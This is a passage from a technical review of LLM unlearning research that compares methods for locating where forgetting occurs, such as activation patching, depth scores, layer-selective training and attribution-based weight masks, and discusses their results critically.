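In an appendix, Hong and colleagues report a stricter version of the experiment, meant to isolate the effect of each part. In the main version, restoring attention in one layer also changes the input to the MLPs above it, so their coefficients move partway back to their original values. From the stricter version, they conclude that restoring attention had worked partly by correcting the coefficients of the final MLPs, and they take this as further evidence that those coefficients account for most of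 the effect.

This clarifies how a restored signal reaches the output, but it doesn't answer the objection about what contributed to the late coefficients before anyone copied them.

The comparison also doesn't separate changes in weights from changes in activations. A coefficient can change because the MLP's keys changed or because its input changed, and restoring the coefficient corrects both. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could restore the original key weights in the last three MLPs but keep the unlearned model's input to them. If the answer returned, unlearning would have acted on those MLPs. If it didn't, the cause would probably be earlier in the model. Hong and colleagues' three experiments show that the late coefficients carry the effect to the output, but not whether training produced it there.

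### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the unlearned model into the original. Their Unlearning Depth Score is based on whether the original model's later layers can still produce the answer from those activations. If they can, the activations still contain the information needed to produce it.

They work with TOFU, where a retain model is available, and score only the part of each answer that contains the fact, such as "Seoul, South Korea" in "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul, South Korea". They give the model the question and the correct words before the fact, so it never has to generate those words. The calculation for one question and one layer $\ell$ has two stages.

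1. Copy the retain model's residual stream after layer $\ell$ into the original model, only at the positions that predict the fact's tokens. Let the original model finish, and measure how far the log probability of the right tokens falls:

$$\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s^{\text{ret}}_{t,\ell}\right).$$

2. Do the same with the unlearned model's residual stream:

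$$\Delta^{\text{unl}}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s^{\text{unl}}_{t,\ell}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the fact, $s_t$ is the original model's log probability for token $t$, and the other terms are the log probabilities after patching. The retain model never learned the fact, so $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}$ shows how much the original model depends, at that layer, on something that only the forget set could have taught it. Lee and colleagues drop layers where this drop is 0.05 or less. For each remaining layer they compute the share of the drop that the unlearned model reproduces,

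$$R_{\ell} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_{\ell}}{\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The score for the question is the weighted average

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}\,R_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}}.$$

A score of 0 means the fact is fully readable from the unlearned model's activations, and 1 means it is no more readable than in the retain model.

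Lee and colleagues checked the Unlearning Depth Score on models whose training data they knew. A Llama model with one billion weights scored 0.153 when trained without 10% of the forget set and 0.496 when trained without half of it. They also tested how well the score separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, where perfect separation would give 1 and guessing would give 0.5. The Unlearning Depth Score got 0.971, while a measure based on CKA, the similarity measure that Xu and colleagues had used, got 0.648. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

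Only stage 1 needs a retain model. When Lee and colleagues ranked 150 unlearned models by stage 2 alone, the order was almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Developers without a retain model could therefore still compare methods, though they would lose the scale from 0 to 1.

### One answer, layer by layer

Lee and colleagues give the layer values for one question whose answer contains "historical fiction". The unlearned model comes from IdkDPO, which uses DPO to make the model prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. They compare their score with the logit lens, which uses the same formulas but skips the layers between an intermediate activation and the unembedding. The logit lens shows which tokens that activation makes most likely.

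| Layer | Patching: drop with retain model | Patching: drop with unlearned model | Patching: ratio | Logit lens: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 or less | – | – | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

For patching, the weighted average of these rows is

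$$\frac{0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436}{0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713} = \frac{0.862}{4.249} \approx 0.203.$$

The published score is 0.209 because it also includes the even-numbered layers. The logit lens gives 0.801, which suggests that unlearning erased most of the fact, while patching suggests that most of it remains.

The two methods agree at layer 15, the last layer, because no layers come between it and the unembedding. At layers 7 to 13, applying the unembedding directly to the unlearned model's activations no longer yields "historical fiction", but the original model's remaining layers can still turn those activations into the right answer. Lee and colleagues infer that unlearning distorted the activations without removing the information.

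The last row also shows how little this model forgot. A drop of 0.436 in log probability leaves each token with about 65% of its original probability on average. If the unlearned model's unembedding hardly changed, the model would still strongly favour "historical fiction" when given the words before it. Training on refusals seems mainly to have changed how the answer begins, which Lee and colleagues' procedure skips, so the low score here doesn't show that a late block hides the fact.

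The same point may explain a pattern in IdkNLL, which trains the model on refusals with the ordinary loss. One IdkNLL model scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but between 0.025 and 0.049 on names, titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper processing. A simpler explanation is that "Yes" is the first word of the answer, so the procedure measures the model at the position where it has learned to start refusing.

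### Scores by method and training settings

The next table gives the scores for eight methods on the 10% version of TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B. Lee and colleagues selected one configuration of each method for its combined results on memorization, privacy and utility. They did this before adding their own score to the privacy measure.

| Method | What it trains | Unlearning Depth Score |
|---|---|---|
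| UNDIAL | Imitation of the original model's outputs with the right token's score lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | DPO with a plausible wrong answer preferred to the right one | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | NPO without the comparison to the original model, adjusted for answer length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | DPO with a refusal preferred to the right answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Activations at one layer pushed toward a random vector | 0.667 |
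| NPO | The right answer as dispreferred | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Ordinary training on refusals | 0.251 |

These results test the claim that output-based losses act only at the end of the network. A change confined to the unembedding would score 0, because every patched run uses the original model's unembedding. If unlearning changed only the last few layers, the residual stream before them would be the same as in the original model, so all the earlier layers would get a ratio of 0. The score could then be no higher than the last layers' share of the total weight.

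The "historical fiction" example gives a rough idea of this limit. The following figures fill in the even-numbered layers with the average of their neighbours:

| Layers changed, out of 16 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Last one | 0.22 |
| Last two | 0.42 |
| Last three | 0.59 |
| Last four | 0.73 |

If other questions have similar profiles, gradient difference must have changed layers before the last two, NPO layers before the last three, and AltPO layers before the last four. All three methods compute their loss at the output, but they changed what the middle of the network passes on.

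Training settings can matter as much as the loss. When Lee and colleagues included their score in selecting the training settings, the best learning rate for NPO rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005, while the number of epochs stayed at ten. NPO's score rose by 0.199 to about 0.82, about the same as AltPO's. AltPO gained only 0.016 when training went from five epochs to ten. A statement such as "NPO acts on the late layers" is therefore incomplete without the learning rate. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that changes in activations depend mostly on how severe the unlearning is.

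A high score does not always mean that the fact is gone. Clipping counts any damage beyond the retain model's level as complete erasure, so a model with ruined activations would score 1. The score can also be high when the fact is only masked. RMU adds a large-norm vector that the original model's later layers did not encounter in training, and this alone may prevent them from using the fact. Arditi and Chughtai's experiment makes this plausible, because removing the added direction restored much of an RMU model's lost accuracy.

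The score also doesn't show which weights changed. Lee and colleagues patch only the positions that predict the fact, so damage to an earlier lookup may show up several layers late, as in Xiang and colleagues' comparison.

They also compared four places to patch within each layer to see which carries the signal. Replacing the full residual stream with the retain model's had the largest effect at every layer, and the gap between it and the other three grew in later layers. This supports their choice to patch the residual stream, but the result is expected because the residual stream includes the output of every earlier block. The test doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs hold TOFU facts.

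Given these limits, the depth scores are compatible with Hong and colleagues' results. If unlearning changes activations from the middle layers onward, the coefficients of the last MLPs will change too, and restoring them will repair the output. The studies also used different models and facts, so late layers may well have mattered more in Hong and colleagues' models than in Lee and colleagues'.

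### Original activations in a model that never learned the facts

A third option is to put the original model's activations into the retain model. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *TULIP* with Llama-3.1-8B and the 5% version of TOFU. For each token of a forget-set answer, they ran the retain model on the question and the preceding words of the answer. At one layer, they replaced the retain model's residual stream vector at the final position with the original model's vector, then ran the remaining layers of the retain model.

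The retain model alone predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, since many words in an answer follow from the question or from grammar. It predicted all of them when given the original vector. The retain model's weights could not have supplied the missing facts, so the single copied vector must have carried them.

The 100% figure is less informative than it sounds, because copying at the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed when only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. How early the copied vector works matters more. Kim and colleagues define each token's boundary as the earliest layer where copying succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. They call the computation up to the boundary "formation" and the computation after it "readout". The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the retain model could not predict unaided.

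This boundary marks the layer where the answer is ready at the final position, which may be several layers after the model looks the fact up. The variation still matters for claims about where unlearning acts, because an update to layer 20 may interfere with forming one answer but only with reading out another.

The experiment also complicates restoration tests. The retain model is the standard for successful unlearning, yet a vector from the original model made it give every forgotten answer. So if restoring late activations to an unlearned model brings back an answer, the answer may have come from the activations themselves, even if the model had lost the facts. Hong and colleagues had no retain model for concepts learned in pretraining, so they could not check how much their restoration would recover in a model without the knowledge.

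A study of image classifiers ran into this problem directly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 unlearning methods to vision transformers that had learned to sort images into ten classes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation into a larger set of features of which only a few are active at once, to find features specific to the forgotten class. They then moved each of those features toward its original value:

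$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}}).$$

Most methods looked reversible. On one dataset, a model unlearned with random labels went from 0% to 100% accuracy on the forgotten class. But a pretrained model fine-tuned only on the other nine classes, the equivalent of a retain model, also went from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general visual features the model learned in pretraining.

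The strength of the intervention is another possible explanation. The experiment uses $\alpha = 10$, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned model becomes 20, ten times its original value. The experiment's success shows that the later layers can still respond to such a strong signal, but it gives little evidence about whether the unlearned model could have produced that signal itself.

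A lack of recovery is also hard to interpret. EU-K, a method that resets some of the network's layers, showed no recovery, which Jang and colleagues count as deletion. But the result would be the same if the restored features were intact in the layers below and the reset layers could no longer use them.

### Choosing a layer for each input

Kim and colleagues based an unlearning method, TULIP, on the boundary between formation and readout. Finding the true boundary requires a retain model, so TULIP estimates it by applying the logit lens to the original model and taking the earliest layer from which the correct token stays ranked first. Lee and colleagues' warning about the logit lens applies less here because it concerns models that unlearning has already distorted.

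At the estimated layer, the method trains the model to reduce

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \cos^2\left(\phi(h),\, w\right),$$

where $\phi(h)$ is the residual stream vector after the final normalization and $w$ is the unembedding row of the right token. The loss is zero when the two are perpendicular, which means that the vector pushes neither toward the token nor away from it. Only the layers up to the boundary receive a gradient from this loss. A retain term keeps activations on the retain set close to the original at every layer.

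On the 5% version of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP reached an average forget quality of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the next best method, 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU. Its utility score of 0.94 matched the best of the others. On WMDP, it lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, compared with 45.2% for RMU in the same tests, and its cybersecurity accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7%. Results on smaller models were less consistent. On the 10% version of TOFU with a model of three billion weights, TULIP's forget quality was only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for LUNAR, which steers activations toward refusals. Reducing the weights of the larger model to 4 bits each cut TULIP's forget quality to 0.30.

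To test whether the choice of layer was responsible, Kim and colleagues moved the loss a fixed number of layers before or after the estimated boundary. Forget quality was highest at the boundary. No single layer used for all inputs did as well as choosing a layer for each input. The best fixed layer was close to the last one, much deeper than the layers that work well for RMU on WMDP. Their explanation is that a loss near the output reaches the formation layers of more inputs, but also changes layers used to read out other answers.

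They then applied existing losses at the estimated boundary of each input, in one run per method:

| Method | Utility, usual position | Utility, at the boundary | Forget quality, usual position | Forget quality, at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
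| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

The clearest gains were in utility, which rose to about 0.94, the level of the retain model, for all three output-based losses. Cutting the later layers off from the forget loss removed most of the collateral damage without making forgetting worse, which suggests that updates to those layers were harmful and unnecessary. The gains in forget quality are less certain. NPO's forget quality varied by about 0.17 between runs in the main experiment, more than it improved here. Gradient difference remained far from successful unlearning in either position.

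## Training only MLP, attention or selected layers

Kim and colleagues reduced damage by cutting the later layers off from the forget loss. Other researchers freeze most of the model. They run an unlearning method that can change only one kind of module or a block of layers, then compare how much the model forgets with how much other ability it loses.

If training only the attention weights makes a model forget, then changing attention is sufficient for forgetting, but unrestricted training might not have relied on those changes. In the Michael Jordan example, training only the layer 1 head could stop the model from answering "basketball", and so could training only the layer 5 MLP or only layer 30, even though only layer 5 stores the fact.

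When training only the chosen weights fails to produce the change, the reason is also unclear. Those weights may be unable to produce it, or the learning rate, the number of steps or the number of trainable weights may have been too small.

### Adapters on attention and on the MLP

In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested where to place LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices. They tried to remove memorized text, rather than facts, from GPT-Neo-125M, a 12-layer model. Each forget set contained 32 passages from the model's pretraining data, each 200 tokens long and known to be easy to extract from language models.

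Two measures were taken after every epoch: how much the model's continuation of a passage overlapped with the real one in ten-token sequences, and the share of the passage's tokens it predicted correctly. A training run counted as successful if both measures fell below the model's level on unseen text within 20 epochs.

Adapters on the query and value matrices alone did not meet these criteria in time, although the original LoRA work recommends that placement for ordinary fine-tuning. Adapters on the MLPs succeeded much more often, with or without adapters on the query and value matrices. They also did better than adapters on all four attention matrices.

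Size may explain part of the gap. An adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns has $r(a+b)$ trainable weights. In GPT-Neo-125M the attention matrices are 768 by 768 and the MLP matrices 768 by 3,072, so the rank of 32 used in this test gives the following totals:

| Adapters on | Trainable weights per layer |
|---|---|
| Query and value | 98,304 |
| All four attention matrices | 196,608 |
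| Both MLP matrices | 245,760 |
| Query, value and both MLP matrices | 344,064 |

The MLP adapters have 2.5 times as many weights as the query and value adapters, but only 25% more than adapters on all of attention, so the comparison with all of attention is better evidence that memorized text is easier to unlearn in MLPs. That comparison may still put attention at a disadvantage, because Cha and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.0002 and attention adapters might need a higher one.

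In Cha and colleagues' tests, training fewer weights did not in itself protect the model, and the loss and the adapters' starting weights made more difference than the number of trainable weights. The original model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 17.8 on a broad sample of text. Gradient difference raised it to 54.2 when training all the weights, and to 129.4 when training rank-16 adapters with 1.6% as many weights. The adapters also needed more epochs to reach the same criteria. With the same adapters, Cha and colleagues' own method raised perplexity to only 24.0. It uses a bounded loss that replaces the right token with the next most likely one, and it starts the adapters from weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

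### The matrix that can switch a neuron off

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* compares individual matrices and applies a harder test. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set with a fixed amount of compute, then measured its loss on that set. A high loss meant that the model had not relearned the material well. The models had 14 million, 135 million and one billion weights. An automated search tuned each method over hundreds of trials and rejected any trial that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05, so a single badly chosen learning rate is less of a concern than in the adapter test.

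| Matrix trained | Result |
|---|---|
| MLP gate matrix, or the first MLP matrix in a two-matrix MLP | Most consistent improvement |
| MLP up matrix, attention value matrix, attention output matrix | Possible targets |
| MLP down matrix, attention query and key matrices | So much damage to retained abilities that freezing them is better |

The good and bad targets do not divide into MLP and attention. The matrix that holds the value vectors is among the worst, along with the query and key matrices. (The smallest model, Pythia-14M, stores its query, key and value matrices as one, so the distinctions within attention come from the other two models.)

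The proposed explanation is that only the gate matrix, or the first matrix in a two-matrix MLP, can switch off a neuron (one key together with its value vector). Once a neuron is off, backpropagation can't update the weights leading into or out of it, so further training can't easily revive it.

The formulas for a three-matrix MLP make this more precise. For one neuron, let $g$ and $u$ be the outputs of the gate and up matrices, $v$ the value vector, and $q$ the gradient that arrives from the residual stream. The neuron's coefficient is $m = f(g)\,u$, and the gradients are

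$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = f(g)\,u\,q, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = f(g)\,(v \cdot q), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = f'(g)\,u\,(v \cdot q).$$

There are three ways to silence the neuron on forget-set text, and they leave different routes for relearning:

| How unlearning silences the neuron | Gate gets a gradient? | Up gets a gradient? | Value vector gets a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
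| Gate output so negative that $f$ and its slope are near zero | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Up output of zero | No | Yes | No |
| Value vector of zero | No | No | Yes |

Fine-tuning can restore the content of a value vector that unlearning has erased, because the vector's coefficient is still active. If unlearning closes the gate instead, hardly any gradient reaches the neuron. Altering coefficients while leaving the value vector unchanged therefore resists relearning best. Hong and colleagues, however, treat this pattern as a sign that the knowledge is still there.

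One weakness of this explanation is that Llama models use a function $f$ that approaches zero for very negative inputs without reaching it. At $g = -10$, its slope is about 0.0004 in size, compared with about 1 for a strongly active neuron. Plain gradient descent would barely change such a neuron's weights, but Adam could still change them by full steps if the gradient's sign stayed the same. A closed gate also protects the neuron only on inputs that keep it closed. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer, the same text may produce a different input and reopen the gate.

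### Adding attention to an MLP edit

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates only the MLP output matrices in four consecutive layers, although MUDMAN advises against training these matrices based on its comparison. On forget-set text, KUDA's loss reduces the cosine similarity between the new and original activations after the last of the four layers. A null-space projection largely removes the part of each update that would affect retain-set text.

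To test the restriction to MLPs, they made a second version that also trains the attention value matrices in the same four layers. The figures below are accuracy on WMDP biosecurity, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU, in that order:

| Model | Original | MLP output matrices | MLP output and attention value matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.8 / 43.8 / 58.1 | 29.9 / 26.8 / 57.1 | 41.4 / 27.9 / 33.1 |
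| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 / 41.8 / 63.3 | 29.2 / 25.0 / 60.6 | 28.3 / 25.0 / 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.2 / 45.1 / 73.0 | 28.4 / 26.2 / 68.9 | 27.5 / 25.9 / 45.8 |

Training the attention value matrices along with the MLP output matrices hardly improved forgetting in two models, weakened it in the third, and damaged general knowledge in all three. The number of added weights can't explain the damage. In Zephyr-7B, an attention value matrix has about 4 million weights and an MLP output matrix about 59 million, so adding the value matrices increased the trainable weights by only 7%, yet it lowered the MMLU score by 24 points. Fang and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs because attention gathers information from the context, which almost every task needs.

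However, the second version kept the first version's other settings, and attention may need gentler ones. The search in the MUDMAN experiments, which tuned settings separately, found that the attention value matrix was a possible target. The *KUDA* comparison also doesn't include a version that trains only attention.

The two studies' results differ more sharply for the MLP output matrix. In the MUDMAN comparison, training it harmed general performance too much, yet Fang and colleagues changed it in Zephyr-7B and lost only one point on MMLU. Their projection directly protects retained text, their models are much larger, and their scores were measured before any relearning. The loss in general performance seems to depend on the training method as well as on the matrix.

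### Choosing layers by causal tracing

Fang and colleagues chose their four layers with causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a run with a corrupted prompt. They proceeded as follows:

1. Trace 1,000 factual statements, restoring MLP and attention outputs separately. A layer's MLP score is the average gain in the probability of the right answer when its MLP output is restored.
2. Take the ten layers with the highest MLP scores and list them by depth.
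3. Start from the middle of this list and form a window of four consecutive layers around that layer. Accept the window if at least three of its layers are in the top ten. Otherwise move on to the next deeper layer in the list.

For Zephyr-7B this gave layers 6 to 9. They then trained other blocks for comparison:

| Layers trained | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Highest MLP scores | Poor forgetting, severe damage |
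| 6 to 9 | Chosen by the procedure | Good forgetting, little damage |
| Around 10 to 12 | End of the region with high MLP scores | Severe damage |
| 12 to 15, or 21 to 24 | Middle, or deep | Poor forgetting |

Blocks between layers 4 and 9 worked about equally well, and blocks with high MLP scores generally did better than blocks where attention scored highest.

The scores therefore point to a broad region but do not predict the best layers within it, since the highest-scoring block was one of the worst. Fang and colleagues start from the middle of the list because they had already seen that both ends of the region worked badly, so the success of layers 6 to 9 is partly a result of how they were chosen.

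It's also unclear whether the scores depend on the forget set. Fang and colleagues found nearly the same profile for general facts, questions about Harry Potter and questions about recent news. They therefore trace each model only once, which saves two to three hours per additional dataset. But a score that barely changes with the topic can at most show where a model handles facts in general, not where Zephyr-7B keeps its knowledge of virology.

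Fang and colleagues compute the loss after the last trained layer, so moving the trained block also moves the loss. Training layers 21 to 24 may have failed because few attention blocks remain above the loss, as with RMU at late steering layers, and not because those layers lack relevant knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, their procedure chose layers close to those Li and colleagues had found for RMU by trial and error, and the results were nearly the same. In the same tests, RMU scored 29.2% on biosecurity, 27.9% on cybersecurity and 56.9% on MMLU. Their method's advantage over RMU was much larger on Qwen3-8B, where RMU left biosecurity accuracy at 36.5% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 60.0%.

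Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with causal tracing in *ZeroUnlearn*. Their method changes the MLP output matrix with a formula instead of gradient steps. It maps the key for a subject to a neutral output, such as one that leads the model to end its reply, and makes the new output perpendicular to the old one. In the Llama models, restoring the MLP output at the subject's last token helped most in the lowest layers, but editing those layers badly hurt general ability, so they edited middle layers, where restoration at the last token of the *prompt* helped most.

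The formula takes its keys from the subject's last token, but the tracing result used to select the layer concerns a different position. The edit can still work. A gradient-based variant for large batches, used to remove 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B, lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers from 22.1% to zero on one dataset, but only from 33.8% to 25.3% on another. On the first dataset, accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%.

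Both studies used causal tracing to identify candidates, then chose among them based on observed damage. Training every MLP would be a useful control, and Guo, Syed and colleagues do this as a baseline for their more selective edits.

### Layers with large gradients

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, chose layers by their gradients instead. They define the "knowledge density" of layer $\ell$ as

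$$K_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L \rVert_1,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $\theta_\ell$ stands for the layer's weights, and the double bars with subscript 1 add up the absolute values of all entries. They then divide by the total over all layers. The density rose sharply in the last two layers. Guo, Wen and colleagues attribute this to those layers' role in producing the output, not to a concentration of knowledge, and leave them out.

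Their method, KUnBR, rests on the idea that ordinary unlearning turns a few layers into "cover layers", which hide knowledge that remains elsewhere and keep the gradient from reaching it. It works in four steps:

1. Run gradient difference on the whole model.
2. Group neighbouring layers into blocks and pick the blocks with the highest density, excluding any that contain the last two layers.
3. Copy a chosen block from the unlearned model into the original model, freeze everything else, and run gradient difference again.
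4. Return the block to the unlearned model.

Each unlearned model was fine-tuned on one part of the forget set and then asked about the rest, to test for hidden knowledge. The fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on WMDP questions from 29.2% to 38.8% when the model had been unlearned with KUnBR, and from 30.5% to 62.4% when it had been unlearned with gradient difference alone.

They also varied which blocks received the extra training. Training blocks near the output hardly lowered accuracy on the forget set. Training blocks near the input lowered it slightly, training an even selection lowered it a little more, and training blocks selected by density lowered it most. The result for blocks near the output fits the earlier derivation that a weight can have a large gradient without storing the fact.

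The procedure could also explain this result. Each block is trained to suppress answers inside the original model, then put back into a model whose other layers differ. Blocks near the output receive input that has passed through many altered layers, so what they learned may no longer apply. Training a block while freezing all the other layers of the same model would avoid this problem.

The density measure is also harder to trust if its highest values, in the last two layers, are treated as an artefact. The gradient may then be misleading elsewhere too, for example in early layers that many later blocks depend on. The results do not vary smoothly with the number of blocks chosen. In a test on the dates of historical events, with the model divided into 16 blocks, accuracy after further fine-tuning was 24.7% when the densest quarter of the blocks was chosen, 50.0% with the densest half and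 15.2% with the densest three quarters. Removing the re-insertion step had a clearer effect, raising accuracy after fine-tuning from 36.0% to 68.3% on the same dataset with Llama-3-8B.

### Selected layers and quantization

Developers often quantize a finished model, rounding its weights to a coarse grid to save memory. This can bring unlearned knowledge back. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) attributes the recovery to the many small changes made by methods that train all the weights. If a change is smaller than the grid spacing, the original and new weights can round to the same value. The paper proposes finding the layers most responsible for the target and making larger changes there. In sample responses at four bits per weight, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO across all weights gave the original answers again, while the layer-selective model kept refusing or answering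 neutrally.

The rounding argument works less well for a whole matrix than for a single weight, because rounding makes the update noisier but does not cancel it on average. Suppose that grid values are 0.008 apart and unlearning moves each weight by 0.0006. If the weights are spread evenly between grid values, 92.5% of them round to the same value as before. The other 7.5% round to the next value and move by the full 0.008, so the average change is still 0.0006.

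*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failure to sharp curvature. Around the unlearned weights, small changes in many directions alter the loss steeply, so rounding errors can undo the forgetting even if the update isn't rounded away. The paper's method also trains only the layers most responsible for forgetting, but mainly to protect retained knowledge. A separate penalty on sensitive weights is meant to make the forgetting survive quantization.

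Forgetting also persisted after quantization in Fang and colleagues' models. Quantizing to four bits lowered biosecurity accuracy from 29.9% to 29.3% in Zephyr-7B and from 28.4% to 26.7% in Qwen3-8B, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by two to four points. These results are compatible with a benefit from selecting layers, but the test did not include a version of the method that trained all layers. A layer-selective method that makes larger changes differs from ordinary unlearning in both the layers it trains and the size of the changes. Raising the ordinary method's learning rate would help separate the two effects.

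### Freezing one group at a time in ordinary fine-tuning

Training only one part of a model tests whether changes to that part are sufficient, and freezing only that part tests whether they are necessary. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) used the second design with careful controls, but for ordinary continued training and fine-tuning, not unlearning. In that paper, "forgetting" means the unwanted loss of old abilities when a model learns from new data, such as Korean text.

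They found much of this forgetting in the unembedding rows of tokens that rarely occur in the new data. In five of six settings, freezing the unembedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the model learned. In the sixth, the smallest model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate used. To rule out an effect of the number of frozen weights, they also froze equally many weights elsewhere. In Pythia-1.4B, freezing 80.6 million weights in the unembedding removed 33.7% of the forgetting, while freezing as many in the attention and MLP blocks removed only 0.4%.

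Han and colleagues attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which turns small but consistent gradients on tokens that are never the right answer into nearly full-sized updates. Which modules caused the forgetting also depended on the data. When the new data were English instructions, freezing all the MLPs removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting, while freezing the unembedding removed at most 12%.

Some of the collateral damage from unlearning could arise in the same way, because a small forget set leaves most of the vocabulary unused. Gradient ascent reverses the updates for unused tokens, but Adam would still enlarge them. Comparing a gradient ascent run that freezes the unembedding with one that freezes equally many MLP weights would show how much of the damage depends on updating the unembedding.

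## Choosing individual weights by attribution score

Han and colleagues used the size of the gradients to decide which unembedding weights to freeze. Several unlearning methods apply this idea to the whole model. They score every weight and train only those with the highest scores. This could in principle train one weight and freeze its neighbour in the same matrix, which choosing whole layers or modules cannot do. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for image classifiers and image generators, and others have since adapted it to language models.

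The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of a loss on the forget set at the original model's weights, and usually a second gradient on the retain set.
2. Combine them into one score per weight.
3. Build a weight mask $m$, with a 1 for each weight in the top-scoring share and a 0 for the rest.
4. Run an ordinary unlearning method, but multiply the optimizer's update $\Delta$ by the mask at every step, so that $\theta \to \theta + m \odot \Delta$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication number by number.

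The choice of score can completely change the selection. Suppose that unlearning may train two of these four weights:

| Weight | Size of forget gradient | Size of retain gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |

Ranking weights by forget gradient alone selects A and B, while ranking them by the ratio of forget to retain gradient selects C and D. If each selected weight moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the forget-set loss, A and B together raise that loss by 0.015, and C and D raise it by 0.005. If the retain gradients have the same signs as the forget gradients, the retain-set loss rises by 0.014 with A and B but by 0.0007 with C and D. Moving C and D three times as far would match the 0.015 increase in forget-set loss with about a seventh of the increase in retain-set loss.

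However, the ratio leaves out the gradients' signs. If A's two gradients had opposite signs, a step that raises the forget-set loss would lower the retain-set loss. A would then be the best weight to train, but its ratio would still be 1.

### WAGLE

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, developed the best-known score for language models. They ask how the forget loss would change if someone rescaled one weight slightly and then retrained the model to do well on the retain set. Let $\epsilon$ hold one scaling factor per weight, and let $L_f$ and $L_r$ be the forget and retain losses. The problem has two levels:

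$$\text{find } L_f(\epsilon \odot \theta^*(\epsilon)) - L_f(\theta_0), \quad \text{where } \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_r(\epsilon \odot \theta).$$

The lower level retrains the weights for the retain set, and the upper level measures the effect on forgetting. Solving this exactly for each of seven billion weights is impossible. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the forget loss as linear near the original weights $\theta_0$ and assume that the retain loss has the same curvature $\gamma$ in every direction. The score for weight $i$ becomes

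$$S_i = \theta_i\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i},$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses. The first term estimates the direct effect of rescaling the weight, and the second corrects for the retraining. Jia and colleagues rank weights by the size of $S_i$, whatever its sign.

The formula follows from the two-level problem less closely than this suggests. If a weight of 0.02 is multiplied by 1.1, the lower level can retrain the weight to 0.0182, which brings the product back to 0.02. Retraining can undo any small rescaling, so the exact score of every weight is zero. The published formula gives other values because its approximation drops a curvature term that would cancel $\theta_i$. $S_i$ is better treated as a rule of thumb and judged by its results.

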